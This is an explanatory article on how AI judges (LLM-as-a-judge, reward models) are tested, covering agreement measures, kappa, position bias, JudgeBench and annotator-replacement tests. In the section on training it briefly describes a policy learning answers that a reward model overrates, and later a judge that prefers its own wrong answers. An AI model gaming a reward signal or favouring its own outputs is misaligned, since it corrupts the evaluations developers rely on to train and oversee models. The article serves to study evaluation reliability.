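# How AI judges are evaluated and how their reliability is measured

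## What an AI judge is and how one is tested

An AI judge is a model that grades, compares or checks the outputs of other AI models. Most judges are large language models, programs that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text, and researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It caught on because human graders are slow and expensive when there are thousands of answers to grade, and the older automatic measures are crude. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by how closely its wording matches a reference text, and Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges* that they often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity. They also don't suit tasks that have no reference text, such as writing a travel blog post.

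A verdict is one decision by a judge on one item. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that gave the method its name, includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 judges two answers to a maths question. The question asks how much a customer pays for five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Answer A is $115 and answer B is $295. GPT-4 was told to compare the answers for accuracy, helpfulness and several other qualities, explain itself briefly, and finish by naming A, B or a tie. It correctly broke the bill down into $100, $90 and $90, but added these up to $295 and chose B. The true total is $280, so both answers are wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the question alone, it found $280, which suggests that seeing the wrong answer had caused its arithmetic error. The right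 verdict is also debatable, because a grader who cares only about correctness would call a tie, while one who gives credit for a near miss would choose B.

A judge can compare two answers, score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or rank a whole list, with or without a reference answer. These formats can give conflicting results. Li and colleagues warn that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet prefer the second when comparing them directly.

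### Three kinds of judge

The simplest kind of AI judge is a prompted model, which is a general-purpose language model given written instructions but no further training. The instructions count as part of the judge because changing them can change its score. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 350 difficult pairs of answers. It scored 51% when told only to choose between the answers and 57% when told to write its own answer first.

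Developers make a fine-tuned judge by training an existing language model further on examples of grading. The examples are either preferences from people or verdicts from a stronger model such as GPT-4. A judge trained on another model's verdicts may well repeat that model's errors.

A reward model gives each answer a single number. Developers train it on pairs in which people have marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and the training pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. In the usual version, which bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

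$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 1 between two scores gives a probability of about 73%, whether the scores are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single answer's score therefore has no meaning as a probability on its own, so a 3 can't be read as "probably correct".

Tan and colleagues call reward models and judges closely related but distinct. Their third category of judge is instead the multi-agent judge, a group of models that reach a verdict together. The difference between reward models and judges hardly matters for testing, because a tester can have the reward model score both answers and count the higher-scoring one as its verdict. In its wide sense, the word "judge" covers all three kinds.

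### What depends on the verdicts

Leaderboards are the most visible use of AI judges. Many rank models by how often each wins a comparison, with a judge picking the winners, so a judge that favours long answers raises the rankings of models that write them. Researchers also use judges in their papers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate long generated texts, reports that half of the papers in a hand-annotated set used LLM judges, and a fifth of those used them for some qualities without any human evaluation.

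In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a trial of this method with 1,000 prompts and eight candidate answers for each. The judges were reward models, and the researchers used two other reward models to score the answers and measure how much better than chance the judges' selections were.

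A judge's errors probably do the most harm in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first build a reward model and then train a language model, the policy, to give answers that score higher. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes the reward model as a proxy for human judgment, and according to *Open Rubric System* (2026) the standard reward is still a single number. The policy learns to give whatever answers score high, including ones the reward model overrates. Developers also use judges to check outputs for safety, where one wrong "safe" verdict can let a harmful answer through.

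Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) complain in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that researchers rarely examine a judge's verdicts beyond comparing them with human labels. Most tests begin with that comparison.

### The common form of a test

A test of a judge needs a set of items, a gold label for each item, the judge's verdicts, and a rule that turns the matches between verdicts and labels into a score. The gold label is the reference answer the tester uses to mark a verdict right or wrong. It can come from people or from a mechanical check, such as running code to see whether it works. A judge benchmark is a fixed set of items with gold labels, built for scoring judges.

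*AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents over long tasks, includes a small, typical test of an AI judge. At least two people, given the question and a reference answer, marked each of 300 answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as correct or incorrect, and a third settled any disagreements. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, gave the same label as the people for 278 of the 300 answers (92.67%).

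Tan and colleagues took their gold labels from automatic checks instead. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each, checked the answers against known solutions, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They showed the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that always picks the first answer gets zero under this rule, but would get about 50% if it saw each pair once in random order.

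The simplest score is raw agreement, the share of items on which the verdict and the gold label coincide. (Papers also call it accuracy or exact match.) It hides a good deal, as an invented example shows. A judge passes or rejects 100 outputs, of which 80 are truly good and 20 truly bad:

| | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 10 | 14 |
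| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The verdict matches the gold label on 76 good outputs and 10 bad ones, so raw agreement is 86%. Sensitivity, the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, is 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity, the share of truly bad outputs that it rejects, is 10 of 20, or 50%, which is no better than flipping a coin.

A stricter judge might pass 68 of the 80 good outputs and reject 18 of the 20 bad ones. Its raw agreement is also 86%, but its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity is 90%. Compared with the lenient judge, it passes two bad outputs instead of ten but rejects twelve good ones instead of four. A developer who screens outputs for harm would want the strict judge, while one who sorts harmless drafts might prefer the lenient judge because it keeps more of the good ones.

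The same split is useful for human raters. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), people judged whether two records described the same thing, and 91.3% of their judgments agreed with the known answers. They got every true match right but only 82.7% of the non-matches.

Raw agreement also overstates how good a judge is when one label dominates. In the example, a program that passed everything would agree with 80 of the 100 gold labels but detect no failures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports this problem among safety judges, which gave the dominant label, such as "safe", so often that their high raw agreement with one another meant little. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that the raters' label frequencies would produce by chance.

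All these figures describe a judge at the item level, meaning the quality of its single verdicts. A leaderboard depends on quality at the system level, meaning whether the verdicts together rank the systems correctly. Suppose system X gives the better answer to 52 of 100 questions and system Y to the other 48. A judge that gets 20 verdicts wrong, ten in each direction, still counts 52 wins for X. A judge that gets only five wrong, all in Y's favour, counts 53 wins for Y and ranks the wrong system first, despite its 95% raw agreement.

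### Reliability and validity

A tester can check a judge's reliability without gold labels by measuring more than once. Reliability is whether a judge gives the same result when the tester repeats the measurement or changes it in a way that should not matter. A kitchen scale that shows 500 grams for a bag of flour, then 540, then 470, is unreliable whatever the bag weighs. Validity is whether a judge measures the quality that its users take it to measure. A judge can be reliable without being valid, just as a spelling test can give every pupil the same mark each week and still be a poor measure of how well they write stories.

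Zheng and colleagues found an example of unreliable judging when GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 chose the first answer, saying it was more detailed. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the other answer, which now came first, and gave the same reason. This is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order.

Rerunning a judge will not expose such a bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and repeated the runs for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself. It also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. The win rate of one position differed by 19 percentage points from the 50% that a neutral judge would produce.

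Researchers classify position bias differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes the terms reliability and validity from the social sciences and assigns random errors to reliability and systematic ones to validity, so a steady lean towards the first answer is a failure of validity. Under the wider definition of reliability given above, it is also a failure of reliability, because the order of the answers should not matter. Under either definition, the tester has to swap the answers to find the bias.

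Validity is harder to check, because it depends on what the user meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use judges, considers a judge's scores valid when one can meaningfully interpret them in relation to the concept as the researcher has defined it. Scores for "helpful" therefore can't be validated until the researcher defines the word. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests validity with two conditions. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and must change it when a small edit alters that quality. At one setting, the seven judges in the study scored 0.945 on the first condition but only 0.319 on the second.

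### Four views of a good judge

People who test AI judges differ on what makes a judge good. Some say it should agree with people, since it stands in for human graders. Others say it should pick the correct answer, whether or not people would have preferred it. A more practical view is that a good judge leads to good decisions, such as keeping the better answer or training a better policy. Measurement theory treats a judge as an instrument that should give reliable and valid scores. By that standard a single accuracy figure is not enough, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures several properties, including resistance to bias and whether different judges make the same errors.

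If most people prefer the answer $295 to $115, GPT-4's verdict in the bookstore example agreed with them, but it was still wrong to call $295 correct. The error might do no harm as one vote among thousands on a leaderboard, but as a training reward it would teach a policy bad arithmetic. Someone studying GPT-4 as an instrument would want to know why it calculated a different sum when it saw other people's answers.

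Rankings of judges can also change with the benchmark. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose gold labels are human preferences, and on JudgeBench, whose gold labels mark the correct answer. On MT-Bench, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had 84.1% raw agreement with the gold labels and OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had 83.3%. On JudgeBench, Llama fell to 66.4% while GPT-oss reached 85.4%. With agreement corrected for chance, Llama ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Its 5th place means little, because all 21 judges scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench and a small difference moves a judge several places. The 19-point gap between Llama and GPT-oss on JudgeBench is more meaningful. Qwen 3 8B, the most self-consistent judge, had the lowest raw agreement on JudgeBench, at 64.5%.

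## First view: a good judge agrees with people

Suppose two chatbots each write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. There is no answer key, and the better post is more or less the one that readers prefer. People who hold the first view say that an AI judge should reproduce human judgment in such cases. Readers disagree with one another, so no judge can match them all, and the natural standard is how often two people agree. If a judge agrees with a human grader as often as another human grader would, a developer loses little by using the judge instead of a person.

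### The study behind the view

Zheng and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 on two sets of human votes. The first set compared six models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to maths. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. The researchers call these voters experts because they considered them more skilled than average crowd workers. The second set was a random sample of 3,000 from about 30,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer.

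GPT-4 judged every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They then worked out how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person gave the same verdict on the same question. These are the results for the first part of the MT-Bench questions:

| | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
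| The majority of people and one person | 90% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The left-hand column is the source of the study's best-known claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, matching the rate at which people agree with each other. That column leaves out ties, which removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, presumably including many of the closest ones. When ties count, GPT-4 still matches the agreement between people, but that agreement is much lower, at 63%.

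Leaving out ties also inflates an inconsistent judge's agreement score, because its contradictory verdicts count as ties and are excluded. On the Chatbot Arena votes, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time without ties, and the older GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64% and 54%, so the gap grew from 4 points to 10.

A judge can beat the human figure just by siding with the majority more often than a typical person does, so GPT-4's four-point lead over people doesn't make it a better grader than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The third row of the table gives the highest possible figure, which a judge would reach by always voting with the majority. Without ties, GPT-4 covered almost half the gap between the human figure and this maximum,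 but with ties it covered only three of the eighteen points.

Agreement also rose with the difference between the models' win rates, from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. Some of the comparisons were easy because one of the six models, LLaMA-13B, had not been trained as a chatbot. Average agreement would probably have been lower with more evenly matched models.

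### How agreement varies from task to task

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) covers more than chat answers. The researchers collected 20 datasets with human labels, on tasks such as translation, summaries, dialogue and toxicity, and had 11 models label the same items. Where they could, they gave the models the human graders' instructions. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is separate from the JudgeBench of Tan and colleagues.

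For labels in categories they used Cohen's kappa. For scores on a scale they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when judge and people put the items in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Where several people had labelled each item, the researchers also estimated a human upper bound, the agreement between one person and the combined labels of the group. A few of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o show the range:

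| Task and dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar-natural) | Kappa | 0.84 | No estimate |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes (Recipe-generation) | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of dialogue (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

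A negative kappa means that GPT-4o agreed with people less often than expected by chance. The researchers partly attribute the poor results on safety to guardrails that lead the models to refuse or explain instead of giving a label. But they replaced each missing label with a random one, which should move kappa towards zero, not below it. People hardly agreed with each other about safety either (the upper bound was 0.27). Low agreement among people doesn't explain the result on Topical Chat, where people agreed fairly well and GPT-4o did little better than chance.

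Two other patterns complicate the first view. On tasks with graded scores, every model's scores correlated more strongly with those of non-experts than with those of experts. Every model also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is mostly what judges grade. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well score higher, but a single average would still hide a spread as wide as GPT-4o's.

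### Passing for one of the raters

A tester who takes agreement between people as the standard can turn it into a pass mark. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) did this for a narrower task, scoring a model's answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Three trained annotators scored each of 1,994 answers, and the mean kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. The researchers then tested 54 judges in two steps.

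The first step required a correlation of at least 0.80 between the judge's scores and the average human score, and 36 judges passed. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, but ignores a constant gap between them. If one teacher marks every essay ten points lower than another, their marks correlate perfectly but never match.

The second step was meant to catch judges like that teacher. The researchers calculated the judge's kappa with each annotator, took the average, and compared it with the kappas between annotators:

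$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ is the mean of the kappas between annotators and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is their standard deviation, so $z$ shows how far the judge is from a typical annotator. The researchers called a judge human-like if $z$ was between −1 and 1, and 23 of the 36 judges were. Four scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. The remaining nine, including GPT-4o, fell below −1 and failed. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of only 0.728.

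Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough. The teacher example shows why that is right in principle, but their own data barely support it. The nine judges that failed the second step are the nine with the lowest correlations among the 36, so a stricter correlation threshold of 0.825 would have picked the same 27 judges. The number 27 also depends on the cut-off for $z$, since 33 judges would have passed with the usual statistical limit of 1.96 instead of 1. Han and colleagues also had only three annotators, and so only three human kappas from which to calculate a standard deviation.

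Han and colleagues call the four judges that scored above 1 "super-consistent". These judges may avoid the slips that individual people make, or they may miss subtleties on which people reasonably disagree. The researchers say they can't tell which from their benchmark.

### When a judge may replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that the usual measures never tell a researcher whether a score is good enough. They designed a test with a yes-or-no result, for which a researcher needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. It works like this for labels in categories:

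1. Leave one annotator out. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the absent annotator.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the absent annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. An item on which they are equal counts for both. Call the two proportions $\rho^f$ (for the judge) and $\rho^h$ (for the human).
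3. Subtract a margin $\varepsilon$ from the human's proportion, because the judge is cheaper. The judge wins against this annotator if a t-test shows that $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$.
4. Do the same for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The share of annotators that the judge beats is its winning rate, and it passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

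The suggested margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest margin because replacing them saves the most and their labels tend to be more reliable.

In an invented example, Ana, Ben, Cara and an AI judge each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. The three people all agree on 78 answers, and the judge disagrees with them on 16 of those. On the other 22, one person disagrees with the other two (Ana on 2, Ben on 8 and Cara on 12), and the judge always gives the majority's label.

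Leave Cara out first. On the 12 answers where she stood alone, the judge matches both Ana and Ben while Cara matches neither, so the judge does better. On the 16 where the judge stood alone, Cara does better. On the remaining 72 they are equal, including the 10 where Ana and Ben disagree, because there the judge and Cara each match one of them. The judge therefore does at least as well as Cara on 88 − 4 = 84 answers, and Cara does at least as well as the judge on 88. The same count for all three gives:

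| Annotator left out | $\rho^f$ (judge) | $\rho^h$ (annotator) | Result at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Result at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.84 | 0.98 | No win (p ≈ 0.07) | No win |
| Ben | 0.84 | 0.92 | Win (p ≈ 0.008) | No win |
| Cara | 0.84 | 0.88 | Win (p ≈ 0.002) | No win |

If the three people are experts, the judge beats two of them and passes with a winning rate of 0.67. On the same labels, it beats none of them and fails if they are crowd workers. Before the margin is applied, all three people score higher than the judge, so a pass may show only that the judge is not much worse than the people it would replace.

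Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The margin mattered as much as it does in the example. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. Results also varied within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry.

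MT-Bench was one of the harder datasets. With a plain prompt and a margin of 0.2, no model beat any annotator. By the standard of 2023, GPT-4o still looks as good as a person, since it matched the majority label 68% of the time and pairs of annotators agreed 66% of the time. That comparison favours GPT-4o, because matching a majority is usually easier than matching an individual. The models' failure to beat any annotator isn't conclusive either, since each annotator had labelled only about 82 items and a test on so few can easily miss a real win.

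A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), drops the requirement that the same people label every item. It draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that agreement within the mixed group is not significantly worse than within the all-human group. Models passed in about half of the real-data trials, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

A model can replace one annotator more easily than it can replace the whole group. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) had five people rate each of 3,500 written explanations on several qualities, then replaced one person's ratings with a model's. With the stronger models, agreement within the group mostly held steady or rose. But when they compared the models with the majority of all five people, the best correlation for each quality ranged from 0.54, for spotting unnecessary information,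 to 0.93. Adding a model to a group of two people also helped less than adding a third person.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Bavaresco and colleagues criticize their own method on the grounds that judges and people may agree because they share the same biases. A judge may also have biases of its own that hardly show in its rate of agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 9%. Yet when ties were excluded, the three judges' rates of agreement with people on Chatbot Arena differed by only four percentage points.

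Calderon and colleagues studied a set of summaries in which people had given 89% the top score for consistency, meaning that the summary matches the facts in its source. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores. It passed the test for consistency while larger models failed, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's scores across the whole dataset. The researchers propose giving rare labels more weight to prevent this.

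Many users of judges would never notice such problems. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading journals. In 39 tasks, the papers' researchers compared the model's labels with reference labels, mostly from people. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind.

When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Voters said yes in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. This suggests that many of GPT-4's verdicts were defensible even when people disagreed with them. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had good reasons for those verdicts, because the voters saw an argument for only one side and may have found it persuasive. In the example about Japanese etiquette, GPT-4 had also given the same explanation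 for opposite verdicts, so its explanations are a poor guide to what caused a verdict.

The first view is easier to defend in matters of taste. If readers prefer longer blog posts, a judge that favours them matches readers' preferences, and calling those preferences a bias assumes some other standard of quality. This defence fails when such a standard exists, as it does for the maths and coding questions that Tan and colleagues used. People can prefer the wrong answer to these questions, and human labels contain errors.

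## Second view: a good judge picks the correct answer

A voter who can't follow a mathematical proof may still prefer one of two proofs for its length, confident tone or tidy layout, because finding a wrong step takes knowledge and time. If human labels on hard questions mostly reflect these features, a judge can raise its agreement with people by learning to reward them too. People who hold the second view therefore want to test judges on questions where a tester can verify the answer without asking for votes.

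Tan and colleagues argue that an answer should first do what the user asked, then be correct, and only then have a style that people like. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but ignores the question, so even the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better. Style matters only when two answers are equal on the first two points. The researchers also argue that crowd workers often put style before correctness when a question is hard. They don't measure how often this happens, so this claim rests on plausibility. It becomes more plausible as models improve, because more of their answers will be too hard for an ordinary grader to check.

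### How JudgeBench turns an exam into a test of judges

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on this idea, and their method works with any set of questions that has an answer key:

1. Take hard questions that come with known answers and an automatic way to check a response. The researchers used college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, logic puzzles and competition maths from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.
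2. Have one model answer each question several times, and check every response. The researchers used GPT-4o.
3. Drop the questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. If GPT-4o answered the bookstore question six times, giving $280 four times and $295 twice, the question would stay.
4. Pair a correct response with an incorrect one, and show the judge the pair in both orders. Contradictory verdicts count as wrong, and so do two ties, but one correct pick and one tie earn credit.

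The third step makes the pairs hard by keeping only questions to which a model gave both correct and incorrect responses. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good responses from its bad ones. Of 1,400 questions they drew from MMLU-Pro, only 347 had both kinds of response.

Taking both responses from one model also removes some hints. If they came from two models, a judge might recognize the better model's style, or its own, and choose without checking the answer. In JudgeBench, correct responses average 562 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) and incorrect ones 561, so length doesn't help the judge choose. A further check comes from *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where a judge that relies on the similarity between numerical representations of texts scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, no better than chance.

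The automatic checkers marked some correct responses wrong for small formatting errors, so a judge might have identified the response marked wrong by its formatting rather than by a mistake in the answer. Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check each response, and dropped those where it disagreed with the automatic checker.

Another drawback is that the pairs may be unusually hard for the model that wrote them. The researchers made 270 more pairs from the responses of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude's score as a judge dropped from 64% on GPT-4o's pairs to 45% on its own. GPT-4o's score also fell, from 57% to 54%, so Claude's pairs seem to be harder in general. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) found that four newer judges also scored lower on Claude's pairs (74% to 78%) than on GPT-4o's (81% to 85%).

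### The scores of 2024

The main set has 350 pairs from GPT-4o. These are some of the scores that Tan and colleagues report for 2024 models, with the number of pairs in each subject:

| Judge | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Maths (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 66% | 80% | 86% | 86% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 60% | 66% | 84% | 50% | 64% |
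| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 46% | 45% | 33% | 41% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, did best. The Skywork reward model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite being a specialist built on a fairly small model. Most of the fine-tuned judges scored below 50%.

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on how the judge guesses. A judge that picks a response at random and sticks with it in both orders would score 50%, while one that picks at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. Llama's 41% may therefore only mean that its verdicts change when the order changes, which is a different fault from tending to prefer wrong answers.

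### The scores of 2026

These figures are now out of date. Tan and colleagues later added OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 model, which scored 81% at its highest reasoning setting. It got all 42 coding pairs right but only 68% of the knowledge pairs, perhaps because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Norman and colleagues ran a much wider comparison in March and April 2026. They gave 21 general-purpose models from nine providers the same comparison instructions. Each model gave one verdict on each of 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the 350 pairs from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of earlier datasets that marks one answer in each pair as better. The study produced about 541,000 verdicts, including those from repeat runs and runs with the answers in swapped order.

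The table gives seven judges' raw agreement with the gold labels. The ranks are out of 21 and are based on agreement corrected for chance, as in the researchers' ranking.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 5 | 20 |
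| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% | 15 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 17 | 5 |

The best score on JudgeBench thus rose from 75% to 96% in about 18 months, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the method changed. Norman and colleagues used different instructions and counted one verdict per pair, so a judge no longer lost credit for contradicting itself. The same model, GPT-4o, scored 57% under the earlier method and 67% under theirs. The change matters less for the top models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts on only about 2% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

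Gemini's 0.8-point lead over Opus means little because it amounts to about three pairs out of 350. After correction for chance, Gemini scores lower than Opus. This reversal is hard to explain when each pair has only two possible labels, unless the raw figure excludes some pairs that Gemini judged to be ties.

Newer models haven't scored higher. Subramanian combined each judge's verdicts from the two orders and found scores of 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with extended reasoning. He also cites a score of 93.1% for GPT-6 from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). A judge at this level gets only about 20 pairs wrong, which is too few to tell the best models apart.

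The cheaper judges that people can afford to run on thousands of answers still score well below that. Claude Haiku 5.5 without extended reasoning scored 70.1% in Subramanian's test. *VERA* (2026), a method for adapting judges over time, reached 57% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 62% with a 14-billion-parameter one. A near-perfect score on JudgeBench doesn't mean frontier models can check any kind of work. *AgentJudgeBench* tests judges on 3,808 workflows in which AI agents use software tools. On the hard workflows, judges of every size levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy when they had no reference answer.

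### Two rankings of the same judges

Norman and colleagues say in their abstract that judges moved by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but Llama falls 15 places in their table of scores. By raw agreement it falls 12 places, from 7th to 19th, so the size of the fall depends on the measure.

Across all 21 judges, the published ranks on MT-Bench and JudgeBench have a Spearman correlation of 0.50, so a judge's rank on human preferences only moderately predicts its rank on correctness. The correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.89, which makes sense because RewardBench includes many pairs in which one program or proof is correct and the other contains an error.

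Some of the changes in rank may come from the reasoning settings. To treat the judges alike, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it. DeepSeek V3.2 fell ten places with its reasoning off, and might well have ranked higher with it on. MiniMax M2.7 climbed twelve places, and the list of settings shows no such restriction for it.

Other tests show the same contrast without relying on ranks. GPT-5.6 without reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 83.1% and 82.6% on MT-Bench in Subramanian's study but were 14 points apart on JudgeBench. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones on RewardBench, but that their lead largely disappeared on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

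Supporters of the second view take this as proof that preference labels miss real differences between judges. GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench voters 85% of the time in 2023, and the best judge of 2026 does too, which is striking even allowing for differences in how the two studies counted. But two voters agreed with each other only 81% of the time, so judges may have had little room to improve. Someone who only wants to know which chat answer people will like could reasonably conclude that a cheap judge is good enough and that the task doesn't need a frontier model's extra ability.

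### Does the test measure judging or solving?

A judge can do well on JudgeBench by working out the answer itself and picking the response that matches. To examine this, Tan and colleagues had four models solve the benchmark's questions as well as judge the pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% of the questions and judged 64% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 55% and judged 57% correctly. The four models ranked in the same order on both tasks.

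Solving and judging ability matched much less closely within subjects. All four models were better at judging maths than at solving it, but worse at judging code than at writing it. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly. One likely reason is that a maths problem has a single final answer, which a judge can compare with its own. Two correct programs can look different, so a judge that has written a working program still has to read someone else's and find the bug.

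*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 11 models solve problems and how well they judge answers. Each model judged its own answers against those of seven other models, on pairs where only one answer was correct. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. These correlations probably overstate the link, because a strong model's own answer is usually the correct one in such a pair. A strong model would therefore look like an accurate judge even if it always picked its own answer.

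There are signs of such self-voting in the study. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time when it had got a maths problem wrong and the other model had got it right. It was accurate overall because it could solve most problems, but it was almost useless as a judge on the ones it couldn't solve. Writing longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency in the models Chen and colleagues tested.

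Subramanian's results are more direct, because he changed the judge's access to the solution and kept the pairs the same. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 66% when it had to give its verdict immediately and 84% when it could reason first (though the 84% was measured with the answers in only one order). He also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text, so they can't write out their reasoning. On their own they scored between 67% and 85%. He then had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer to each question and asked the decision models whether each response's final answer agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 then scored between 90% and 93%, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it reasoned and judged by itself.

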